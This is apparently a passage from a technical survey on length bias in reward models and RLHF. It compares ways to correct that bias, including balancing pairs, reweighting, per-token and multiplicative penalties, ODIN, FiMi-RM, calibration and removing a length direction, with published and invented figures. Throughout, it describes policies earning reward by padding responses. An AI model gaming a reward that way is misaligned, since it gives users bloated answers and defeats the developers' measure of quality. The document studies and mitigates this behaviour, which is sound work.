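Padding adds pairs to the training data. An older remedy uses only the natural pairs, dropping or down-weighting some until length no longer predicts which response is preferred. It needs no rewriting, but it reduces the effective amount of training data and changes what a reward model can learn about content.

### Balancing the pairs bin by bin

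Singhal and colleagues sorted preference pairs into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the two responses. In each bin, they counted the pairs won by the longer response and those won by the shorter one, then dropped pairs from the larger group until the counts were equal.

Take 1,000 invented pairs in which the longer response wins 600, with wider bins to keep the table short.

| Length gap in tokens | Longer won | Shorter won | Kept | Dropped |
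|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 150 | 130 | 260 | 20 |
| 50 to 150 | 200 | 150 | 300 | 50 |
| 150 to 300 | 170 | 90 | 180 | 80 |
| Over 300 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 800 | 200 |

The developer loses a fifth of the data. If the longer response wins a share p of all pairs, and at least half the pairs in every bin, the share dropped is always 2p − 1. In the training sets that Singhal and colleagues used, that is about 11% of WebGPT (2,000 pairs), 19% of Stack (19,000 pairs) and 26% of RLCD (10,000 pairs). Very narrow bins drop slightly more pairs, because in some of them the shorter response will win more often by chance.

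Matching discards only 7% of the pairs in the narrowest bin but 45% of those in the widest, where a thorough answer beats a curt one.

Balancing the whole dataset together would drop the same number of pairs but wouldn't always remove the length bias. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 300 tokens and the longer response wins 60% of them, while the other half have a gap of 20 tokens and the longer response wins 40%. The longer response wins exactly half of all pairs, but the length-only toy model would still learn a weight of about 0.13 per 100 tokens, because the large gaps have more influence on the fit.

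Reweighting keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. In the widest bin, the 80 pairs with longer winners would each get a weight of 0.69 and the 30 with shorter winners a weight of 1.83, so that each group adds up to 55. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 940 for the 1,000 weighted pairs, compared with 800 after dropping. But a few pairs with shorter winners count nearly double, as do any mistakes in their labels.

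A developer can also balance only partly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, split pairs by whether the winner was longer or shorter, ignoring the size of the gap, and sampled the two groups at softened rates. If f is the share of longer winners, their new share is

e^(f/τ) / [e^(f/τ) + e^((1−f)/τ)]

where τ is a temperature. With f = 0.6, a temperature of 1 gives 55% and a very high one gives almost 50%. A temperature below about 0.49 would make the skew worse than it was.

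They used length balancing to train small reward models that choose data for DPO, and added a length penalty to the reward model's loss. Removing both measures led to a worse policy, but that doesn't show how much balancing contributed on its own. Setting only the penalty to zero also made results worse, so balancing alone was probably not enough.

### Keeping only pairs of near-equal length

A stricter method keeps only pairs whose two responses are about equally long. How much data this discards depends on the dataset. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) draws 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection, and the two responses differ by fewer than 30 words in only 17,029 of them. Keeping only those pairs would discard 77% of the data.

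Pairs sampled from a single model are closer in length to begin with. *Pre-DPO* (2025) reports an average normalized length difference of 0.465 in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but 0.296 and 0.224 in versions with responses resampled from the models being trained.

*Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) used length-matched pairs to train models to write more varied stories. Two language models each wrote short stories and redrafted them for variety, and DPO trained each model to prefer its redrafts. A pair stayed in the data only if the two lengths were within five words of each other and the redraft scored higher on both diversity and quality. Just over 3,000 of 200,000 pairs met these conditions. The length limit was probably not the main reason so few did, since length differences before filtering had a standard deviation of only 11 words. If those differences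 were roughly normal, about a third of the pairs would have met the limit.

The limit did prevent a new bias toward short responses. An earlier method that selected for diversity without the limit picked winners about 50 words shorter than the losers, because the diversity measure favors short texts. Selecting pairs for any feature that correlates with length can therefore reintroduce length bias, toward either shorter or longer responses.

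Near-equal pairs are less effective than balanced pairs at removing an existing bias. Like the relabelled equal-length pairs described earlier, they don't change w in the length-only toy model, whereas balanced pairs have length gaps and so move w towards zero.

### What balancing did to accuracy

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on balanced data and tested them on the same held-out pairs as the standard models. The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between score and length among eight responses to one prompt. It also includes two other changes to the data. The first kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had little confidence, about half the training set, in case a few easy examples were causing the bias. The second, the augmentation mentioned earlier, added random pairs in which a response to the prompt is preferred to a response to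 a different prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing nearly removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but it lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 points. Accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, which is only about two standard errors above chance with about 1,600 test pairs and below the 55.7% from always picking the longer response.

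A reward model can be expected to lose some accuracy when it stops using a cue that helps on skewed test data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* gives this explanation for its results, in which accuracy fell on pairs where the longer response won and overall accuracy fell slightly.

The drops in accuracy here are too large for that explanation. In the skill-and-lean model from the previous section, a balanced reward model with no lean and 52.6% accuracy has a skill of 0.10. Adding any amount of lean toward length could raise its accuracy on WebGPT to about 55.7% at most, well below the standard model's 61.5%. On Stack, the same calculation gives a maximum of 63.7%, compared with the standard model's 70%. Balancing therefore seems to have damaged the models' judgement of content as well. Lost data is unlikely to be the whole reason, since balancing may have removed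 only 11% of the WebGPT data.

The two-weight toy model suggests another reason. The natural pairs there required 1.5w + c = 0.405, where w is the credit for length and c the credit for useful points. After balancing, the longer response wins half the time, so the requirement becomes 1.5w + c = 0. The reward model can meet it by giving no credit to either, or by giving credit to useful points and subtracting the same amount for the words they take. Either way, a fuller answer gains nothing on average, even if raters preferred it for good reasons.

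Balancing is the right correction if the skew comes purely from raters' preference for long answers. To the extent that longer answers win because they are better, balancing removes real information about quality.

Random pairs did better in this comparison. They reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy.

### Why a preference for length can survive

On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward stayed at 0.62 after balancing. The reward model must still be rewarding something else that correlates with length, because a model whose only input was length would learn a weight of zero from balanced pairs.

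The length skew may differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose the longer response wins 400 of 500 pairs that ask for an explanation and 100 of 500 that ask for a simple fact. The data as a whole is balanced, but a reward model that takes the prompt as input can still learn to favor length in explanations. Balancing within each kind of prompt would fix this but would mean dropping more pairs.

The reward model may also have learned a feature that is unrelated to length in the training pairs but related to it in a policy's responses. RLCD's winners and losers come from a model prompted to give good or bad answers. A reward model trained on them might learn to favor friendly offers of further detail, for example, and the policy's responses with such offers could be longer. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a gap between the data used to measure a bias and the responses that a policy produces.

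Singhal and colleagues' own explanation is that a few easy pairs dominate training, since equal numbers of pairs with longer and shorter winners don't guarantee equal influence. If the pairs with longer winners are easy and those with shorter winners are confusing, the reward model will mostly learn from the first group. None of these explanations has been tested on RLCD.

Kim and colleagues note that content and length vary together in natural responses. Balancing only selects among such responses, so even perfect balancing never gives the reward model the same content at two lengths. A model that rewards extra words and penalizes useful points would also satisfy 1.5w + c = 0. Other variation in real data makes this unlikely, but only an edited pair directly tests whether padding increases reward.

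### Weighting pairs by their effect

Wang, Donoway and Murfet's method, called patterning, weights each training pair by its estimated effect on the bias, not by length. They applied it to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B.

They measure bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts in which each right and wrong answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the Easy split the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the Hard split the wrong answer does, and in the Normal split the styles match. A reward model that favors elaborate answers does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

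They first sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data. They then checked, for every training pair, whether copies with a lower loss on that pair also had a lower loss on each split. In symbols, the effect of pair j on the loss φ of a split is

χ_j = −Cov(φ, ℓ_j − L)

where ℓ_j is the loss on the pair, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the copies. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that split. From all these values they solved for the smallest change in weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and trained a new reward model with those weights. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the winner and the loser.

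| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |

These are averages of five runs. In terms of skill and lean, the lean toward elaborate answers fell from 1.13 to 0.38, and skill fell from 0.82 to 0.65. That is a much better tradeoff than Singhal and colleagues got from balancing. However, Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to test the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

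Length explains only a small part of the weights, which had a correlation of −0.23 with how many more words the winning response had than the losing one. When Wang and colleagues tried weights based on length alone, at the same overall strength, Hard accuracy rose above Easy accuracy and the RewardBench 2 score fell much further. Balancing might need weaker weights than these, so the result is a reason to be cautious about crude reweighting but doesn't show whether balancing works.

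Their method also lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The cause was mostly 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal. Their average weight had dropped to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When Wang and colleagues reset those weights to 1, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3 and the gain on Hard remained. Ordinary balancing carries the same risk, because it removes the most pairs from the group in which a long answer beats a very short one. A developer should exempt pairs with refusals or balance them separately.

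Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs, but the weights can be reused. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a 2B Gemma model and 13.6 on a 27B one, and by only 2.8 on a Llama model.

### Matching in DPO

Developers can match DPO's training pairs in the same way. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a model's implicit reward to pick winners, which averaged 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Subtracting a small length penalty from the reward before picking changed the average gap to −21 characters. Individual bins can still be skewed when the average is near zero.

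DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. SamPO, described in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), down-samples tokens so that the two responses count more equally, without discarding any pairs. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) concludes that existing DPO remedies, including down-sampling, either struggle to control length or reduce performance, but this is a summary of earlier work rather than a new comparison.

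### When matching is the better choice

Matching makes most sense when a developer has far more pairs than the training run needs. The developers of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, and at that scale discarding a fifth to match lengths matters little. With 18,000 pairs, as in WebGPT, matching isn't worth the lost data.

Matching is also safer when no editing model can be trusted to preserve content, as may be true for specialist subjects, code or less common languages. The matched data contains only unedited responses from people or models, so there are no claims invented by an editor to check for and no editing style for the reward model to detect. A small set of padded copies, checked by hand, is still useful as a test, because matched pairs can't show whether padding earns reward.

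Combining full balancing with padded pairs can remove the credit for useful points along with the credit for length. In the two-weight toy model, adding ties to the natural pairs leaves useful points with their full credit, c = 0.405, but adding ties to balanced pairs gives w = 0 and c = 0. Unless the skew toward length is clearly the raters' mistake, a developer who can make good padded pairs should leave the natural ones unbalanced.

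## Length penalties and corrections to the reward

Padding and matching both change the preference pairs. A developer can instead keep the pairs and correct the reward while training the reward model, after training it, or during policy training. These corrections need little or no new data. But a response's length doesn't show whether its extra words are padding, so each correction relies on an assumption about how quality varies with length.

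### A fixed charge per token

The simplest length penalty subtracts the same amount, α, for every token:

corrected score = R(x, y) − α × len(y)

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used a length penalty as a baseline and, following earlier work, set its weight α to 0.001 points per character. At about four characters per English token, that comes to 0.4 points per 100 tokens.

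Suppose someone asks how to thaw a frozen pipe. The short answer is to open the tap and warm the pipe with a hairdryer. The detailed answer adds that you should start at the tap end so the meltwater can escape, and never use a flame. The padded answer is the short one plus filler. The scores for this example are invented.

| Answer | Characters | Score | With α = 0.001 | With α = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
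| Short | 250 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Detailed | 850 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Padded | 850 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The detailed answer is the best one, and the reward model already ranks it first. A penalty of α = 0.001 per character moves the short answer to the top, so the policy would learn to leave out the warning about flames. A penalty of 0.0006 gives the right order, but the range that works is narrow. The reward model adds 0.3 points for 600 characters of filler, so α has to be above 0.0005 to rank the padded answer below the short one. It also has to be below 0.00067 to keep the detailed answer first.

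On another prompt, the reward model might give 0.9 points for the same filler. Offsetting that would take an α of 0.0015, which would reverse the correct ranking on the pipe prompt, so no single α works for both prompts. Real reward models may well vary like this, since the Skywork model's scores rose with length on open-ended prompts but hardly at all on maths problems.

Singhal and colleagues tied the size of the penalty to the spread of the rewards:

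R′ = R + (1 − len(y)/N)σ

Here N is a length that the policy should not exceed, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. Since σ is the same for every response in the batch, the penalty is linear in length, at σ/N per token. With σ = 0.8 and N = 200, each token lowers the reward by 0.004.

On WebGPT and Stack, PPO with this penalty failed to converge, meaning the reward did not rise during training. Singhal and colleagues tried several variants, including a fixed penalty for exceeding a length threshold, and these failed similarly. That makes sense if most of the reward PPO could gain from those reward models came from length.

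Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out that σ alone can't give the right coefficient. The penalty that removes the correlation between reward and length is

α = Cov(R, len) / Var(len) = (correlation × spread of rewards) / spread of lengths

With a correlation of 0.5, a reward spread of 0.8 and a length spread of 50 tokens, α should be 0.008, twice the value from Singhal and colleagues' formula above. If the length spread doubles during training, α should fall to 0.004. Because these quantities shift as the policy changes, Chen and colleagues treated α as a constant to tune. The penalty helped, though less than their own method.

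### Penalties that depend on the reward

GRPO makes linear penalties riskier because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Li and colleagues write the shaped reward as R + λS, where S is a score that is higher for shorter responses, and derive the advantage, the signal that tells GRPO which responses to encourage:

advantage = [(R − mean of R) + λ(S − mean of S)] / standard deviation of (R + λS)

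If all the responses in a group have the same reward, the first term is zero and the standard deviation is λ times that of S. The λ cancels, so even a tiny penalty produces a full-sized update based only on shortness. This happens often when a program marks answers right or wrong, because a group may be all correct or all incorrect. A learned reward model rarely gives identical scores, but nearly identical ones cause a milder form of this effect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training with an additive penalty quickly shortened the responses and lowered the task reward at every λ they tried.

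Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer than others in its group:

R′ = R × 1 / (1 + α × len(y) / average length in the group)

With α = 0.5, a group of two responses with 100 and 300 tokens has an average length of 200, and the factors are 0.80 and 0.57. The longer response ends up 0.21 lower if both have a reward of 0.9, but only 0.02 lower if both have a reward of 0.1. A policy therefore gains little by writing short, bad answers.

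GR³ can still reverse a correct ranking. For example, rescaling can turn rewards of 0.6 for a shorter response and 0.8 for a longer one into 0.48 and 0.46. Here α has to stay below 0.4 to keep the longer response ahead. Li and colleagues calibrate α so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the advantage of representative good responses.

The analysis of GR³ assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but a reward model's scores can be any number. If two responses both score −2, multiplying the shorter one's score by 0.80 and the longer one's by 0.57 gives −1.6 and −1.14, so the longer response ranks higher. Adding a constant to every score would also change the result, although it doesn't change the preferences predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers therefore need to map a learned reward into a positive range before using GR³, and the choice of mapping affects how strongly GR³ penalizes length.

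### Penalties only for correct answers

Where a program can check the answer, a developer can apply the penalty to correct answers only. A 2026 paper by Yuan, Xie and colleagues, which *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) cites, has the idea in its title: *Shorten after you're right*. A common form of the reward, given by Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, is

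R = 1 − γ × len(y) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

With γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8. A correct answer longer than 10,000 tokens would earn less than a wrong one, so γ needs to be small enough for the longest useful solutions.

Peng and colleagues identify a less obvious problem. Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and two wrong ones. The correct answers average 1,500 tokens, so the shorter one should get credit for being short. But the wrong answers count as zero length in the group's average reward, so each correct answer is compared with 750 tokens instead of 1,500. As a result, the shorter answer loses 0.025 in credit and the longer one loses 0.125. The effect is strongest on hard problems, where most answers are wrong and correct ones tend to be long.

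Their fix compares lengths among correct answers only and multiplies the length part of the advantage by the share of answers that are correct. In their tests, a run with a fixed penalty reached 76.1% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 85.1% for a run without one, although the two runs also used different algorithms.

Other designs set the charge in other ways:

- *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, gives full reward for solving a task within N tokens. Beyond that the reward is 1 − α ln(n/N) for n tokens, so each doubling costs the same.
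- Arora and Zanette's formula, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes it, measures how far a correct answer's length is from the average for that prompt, in standard deviations, and squashes the result to between 0 and 1.
- *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) checks whether short or long answers to a question are more often correct. It then subtracts or adds the response's length as a share of the limit. This share never exceeds 1, so a correct answer can't score below a wrong one.

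Adapting the penalty to each problem doesn't always help. In an analysis of stored answers, *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that a separate length budget for each problem gave a much more usable training signal than one budget for all. But when the policy was trained and tested on AMC competition problems, a plain global penalty beat every per-problem budget.

Few of these formulas carry over to chat, where no program can check whether an answer is correct. Padded pairs can't help when a program computes the reward, because there is no reward model to train.

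### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate score from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length term to its objective instead. Starting from a reward with α subtracted per token, the usual derivation of DPO gives

loss = −log σ(β × [g(winner) − g(loser)] + α × [len(winner) − len(loser)])

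where g(y) is the log of how much more likely the trained policy is to write y than the starting model, and β sets how strongly DPO holds the policy to its starting point.

In the toy model of natural pairs, the longer response has 150 more tokens and wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405. With α = 0.0027, the length term is +0.405 when the longer response wins and −0.405 when the shorter one does. This accounts for the whole skew, so making longer responses more likely gives the policy no benefit on average. As with any fixed α, it also removes the credit that longer winners earned for their content.

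*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies the likelihoods in the loss, aiming to separate a preference for verbosity from a preference for complete information.

### Separating length inside the reward model

ODIN, Chen and colleagues' method, puts two scoring layers, called heads, on the same language model. Training pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score not to. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head, which adds nothing to tune during policy training.

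Unlike balancing, ODIN keeps every pair, but it has the same weakness. A score uncorrelated with length can't give full credit for useful points that take more words.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, try to keep the legitimate part of the preference for length. They use two heads as well, and add a third component that reads only the prompt:

score = quality(x, y) + p(x) × length score(x, y)

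The weight p(x) can be large for a request for a full explanation and small for a request for one fact. To keep the heads apart, the training loss includes

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

plus a term that pushes the two heads' weights towards being perpendicular. The extra components add only 0.75% to the time needed to score a response.

They trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, and reported failure rates on two groups of test pairs. The groups appear to be pairs where the longer response was preferred and pairs where the shorter one was. The table converts the failure rates to accuracies, then to skill and length lean as defined earlier.

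| Training method | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Skill | Length lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Balanced pairs | 55.7% | 62.8% | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| ODIN | 54.9% | 61.0% | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 69.5% | 53.5% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

ODIN and balancing both overshoot slightly, so that the reward model leans towards short responses, and both lose some skill. Overall accuracy was 62.2% for the ordinary model, 57.9% for ODIN and 63.2% for the prompt-weighted one. (The group figures don't average exactly to these totals, so skill and lean are approximate.)

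The one-point gain over the ordinary model is small, and the remaining preference for length is harder to judge because the prompt component learns from the same labels as the rest of the model. If raters mistakenly prefer padded answers more often on legal questions, for example, the component will learn a high weight for length there, just as it would if people asking legal questions wanted more detail. A policy could then earn reward by padding its legal answers.

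### Matching scores across lengths

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into length bins and add a penalty to the reward model's loss when the scores in different bins have different distributions:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is stricter than a correlation, which can miss a relationship that rises and then falls.

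A variant makes a weaker assumption by comparing winners only with winners and losers only with losers. If long responses win more often because they are better, a long bin contains more winners and can have a higher average score without being penalized.

Wang and colleagues say that the ideal training data would contain the same response at different lengths, but that such examples are very hard to create, as when shortening a 100-token response to 50 tokens. Padding a response is easier than shortening it, though the errors in published edits show that they had reason to be cautious. They also acknowledge that equal score distributions are necessary but not sufficient for ignoring length.

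### Fitting the shape of the bias

Linear penalties assume that every extra token earns the same undeserved reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* introduces FiMi-RM, which learns the shape of the relation instead. Its training has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
2. Train a small network that receives only a response's length and learns to produce values that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.
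3. Continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's output. The two models take turns, eight steps each.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. Suppose the reward model gives 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, and the penalty subtracts 0.004 per token. A response that grows from 20 to 100 tokens gains 0.8 and loses 0.32 to the penalty, so padding still raises the total. One that grows from 100 to 300 tokens gains nothing and loses 0.8, even if the added text is useful. The curve comes from conversations in which most responses were under 300 tokens, so it may look different for policies that write thousands.

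The next table again uses skill and lean, calculated from the published accuracies on pairs with longer and shorter winners.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: skill | Qwen2.5-7B: lean | Gemma2-9B: skill | Gemma2-9B: lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Linear penalty | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| ODIN | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| FiMi-RM | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

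FiMi-RM removed most of the length bias in both models, and nearly all of it in Gemma, with no real loss of accuracy. This is much better than the balancing results on WebGPT and Stack, although the ordinary models here were more accurate to start with than the WebGPT one. The linear penalty hardly reduced the bias, which could be because its coefficient was too small or because the bias isn't linear.

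### Correcting the scores afterwards

Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea to a finished reward model, without further training. They score a large set of responses and fit a smooth curve of score against length using locally weighted regression, which fits many short straight lines and gives nearby points the most weight. They then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

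Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one CPU. Calibration raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, and the most biased models gained the most.

The method assumes that the true quality gap between two responses is zero on average, whatever their lengths. If the curve is at 0.9 for 250 characters and 1.5 for 850, the detailed answer about the frozen pipe goes from 0.4 points ahead of the short one to 0.2 behind. In the two-weight toy model, where longer responses win only because they make more useful points, calibration would remove all the credit for those points.

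Huang and colleagues also tested subtracting a linear penalty before calibrating. In theory, this gives the same result as calibration alone if the smoothing settings are the same. The penalty lowers the fitted curve and the scores by the same amount, so it cancels out.

Calibration pools responses to different prompts, as do FiMi-RM and the correlation and binning terms above. Calibration can therefore leave a length bias among responses to the same prompt, as Fein and colleagues found when they retested it.

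### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues intervene inside the reward model instead. Just before the scoring layer, the model represents each response as a long list of numbers, h, which they treat as a point in space. They collect these points for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions, and average each group. The line from one average to the other, scaled to length one, is the length direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along it:

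h′ = h − (p · h) p

The scoring layer uses h′ instead of h, with no retraining. The table shows the resulting changes. Its within-prompt correlations are absolute values averaged across five reward models.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa: correlation of score and length, RewardBench 2 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B: the same | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.04 |
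| Correlation within prompts, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 accuracy, average of five models | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy of the best-scoring of 64 answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 62.8% |

The correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B rose because that model had been scoring wordy correct answers too low. Removing the direction can therefore correct a bias against length as well as a bias towards it, and so can tie labels. Fein and colleagues describe the accuracy after removal as no worse than before, but it fell by 0.8 points, and their test allowed a drop of up to five.

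One direction may not fully capture a bias, because smaller reward models, or ones trained differently, can encode it along several. The examples used to build the direction also matter. For the AlpacaEval test, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from maths answers.

### Choosing between corrections and padded pairs

| Remedy | Extra work | What to tune | Assumption most likely to fail |
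|---|---|---|---|
| Padded pairs | Editing, checking and reward model training | Share of pairs and type of label | The padding adds no content |
| Linear penalty | Almost none | α, for each reward model and policy | Padding earns the same reward per token on every prompt |
| GR³ | Almost none | α and the reward's range | The group's average length is a fair yardstick |
| ODIN, MMD, FiMi-RM | Reward model training | Weights of the added loss terms | Quality doesn't rise with length |
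| Length weighted by prompt | Reward model training | Weights of the added loss terms | Labels favour length only where readers do |
| Calibration | Seconds, plus scored responses | Amount of smoothing | Quality doesn't rise with length |
| Removing a direction | A few hundred or more paired answers | Strength and choice of examples | One direction captures length and little else |

Padded text is easy to generate, so most of the extra work in using padded pairs is checking the text. The pairs give the developer direct evidence about padding, which corrections based on natural responses cannot provide. A small linear penalty may be enough if the reward model's length bias is moderate and similar across prompts.

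Developers can use padded copies to choose the length penalty α, and to check whether a single α is enough, before any policy training. If scores rise by an average of 0.2 for every 100 tokens of padding, a penalty of 0.2 per 100 tokens offsets the rise. The developer should calculate the rise separately for factual questions, explanations, maths and other kinds of prompt. If the figures are close, one α will do. If they vary a lot, training on the pairs is probably worth the extra work.

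A penalty also combines well with tied pairs. The ties bring the reward for padding close to zero, and a very small α then subtracts a little reward for each extra token, which can counteract the length growth that GRPO itself causes. The developer can change α between policy runs without retraining the reward model, which is an advantage over strict labels. Combining a penalty with strict labels would penalize length twice.

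Combining padded pairs with ODIN, MMD, FiMi-RM or calibration is riskier. Once ties have removed the reward for padding, scores should still rise somewhat with length wherever longer answers are more useful. These corrections would remove this remaining trend as if it were bias, as full balancing does.

Removing a direction combines better with padded pairs because it uses the same kind of data. A developer who has made a few hundred clean padded copies can first use them to find the direction and test how much removing it reduces the length bias. Fein and colleagues' wordy answers came from a prompt that asked for more explanation, so copies padded only with filler should give a direction with less content mixed in. If a second set of copies, padded differently, still scores higher than the originals after the removal, the developer can then train on the pairs.

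## How far response length falls when a policy is trained

Padded pairs, length matching and length penalties all change the reward, but users read only what the policy writes. To find out whether a remedy works, researchers have to train a policy against the corrected reward and measure its responses. They need three average lengths: before training (L₀), after training with the ordinary reward (L₁) and after training with the remedy (L₂). Then

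share of growth removed = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ − L₀)

On Arena-Hard, the Qwen3-8B policy that Li and colleagues trained averaged 1,171 tokens before training (L₀), 2,343 after ordinary GRPO (L₁) and 1,178 after GRPO with GR³, their multiplicative penalty. GR³ therefore removed 1,165 of the 1,172 tokens that ordinary GRPO added, or 99%. Readers need L₁ to tell whether there was any length inflation to stop, and L₀ to tell whether the remedy stopped it or pushed responses below their starting length.

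Each length also needs a measure of quality beside it, because a plain token limit would shorten responses too, by cutting off their endings.

### What length-controlled win rate corrects

Most of these studies measure quality with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts. A judge, usually a language model, compares the policy's response to each prompt with a response from a fixed reference model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's response wins. Language-model judges tend to prefer longer responses, so a policy can raise its win rate by padding its responses.

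Dubois and colleagues proposed the length-controlled win rate in 2024 to correct for this. As Kim and colleagues describe it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the length of its output and the difficulty of the prompt. In simplified form,

log-odds(policy wins) = a + b × d + c × h

where d is the scaled difference in length (positive when the policy's response is longer) and h is the difficulty. The length-controlled win rate is what the fitted formula predicts on average with d set to 0, as if the two responses always had the same length.

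Here are two invented policies, with b = 0.8 for both and difficulty left out:

| Policy | Average d | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | +0.5 | 60% | 50% |
| Short | −0.5 | 45% | 55% |

The long policy has log-odds of 0.41, of which length contributes 0.40. The short policy has log-odds of −0.20, but length lowers them by 0.40, so without this effect it would be ahead of the reference.

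The correction removes the judge's bonus for length but doesn't reward brevity, so a policy that writes twice as much as it needs to loses points only if the judge scores the padding lower. The correction can also go too far, because the regression attributes wins to length even when the longer responses won because they contained more. If nearly all of a policy's responses are longer than the reference's, the prediction at d = 0 is an extrapolation.

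### Results by remedy

In the table below, the OpenLLaMA-3B rows come from Kim and colleagues, and the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD rows from Singhal and colleagues. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma2 rows come from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, and the Qwen3 rows from Li and colleagues.

The last column gives quality with the ordinary reward, then with the remedy. LC is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. H is a win rate against the ordinary PPO policy, so that policy scores 50% by definition. AH is the Arena-Hard score. Neither H nor AH corrects for length.

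| Remedy | Policy | Unit | Before training | Ordinary reward | With remedy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | probably characters | 2,061 | 2,048 | 1,118 | LC 18.97 → 37.18 |
| Balanced pairs | Stack, PPO | tokens | 203 | 257 | 148 | H 50 → 57 |
| Balanced pairs | RLCD, PPO | tokens | 59 | 94 | 82 | H 50 → 44 |
| Random pairs added | WebGPT, PPO | tokens | 100 | 230 | 139 | H 50 → 49 |
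| Random pairs added | Stack, PPO | tokens | 203 | 257 | 256 | H 50 → 58 |
| Random pairs added | RLCD, PPO | tokens | 59 | 94 | 112 | H 50 → 44 |
| Linear penalty | WebGPT, PPO | tokens | 100 | 230 | training failed | – |
| Linear penalty | Stack, PPO | tokens | 203 | 257 | training failed | – |
| Linear penalty | RLCD, PPO | tokens | 59 | 94 | 72 | H 50 → 44 |
| Linear penalty | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | tokens | – | 254 | 227 | LC 58.56 → 57.67 |
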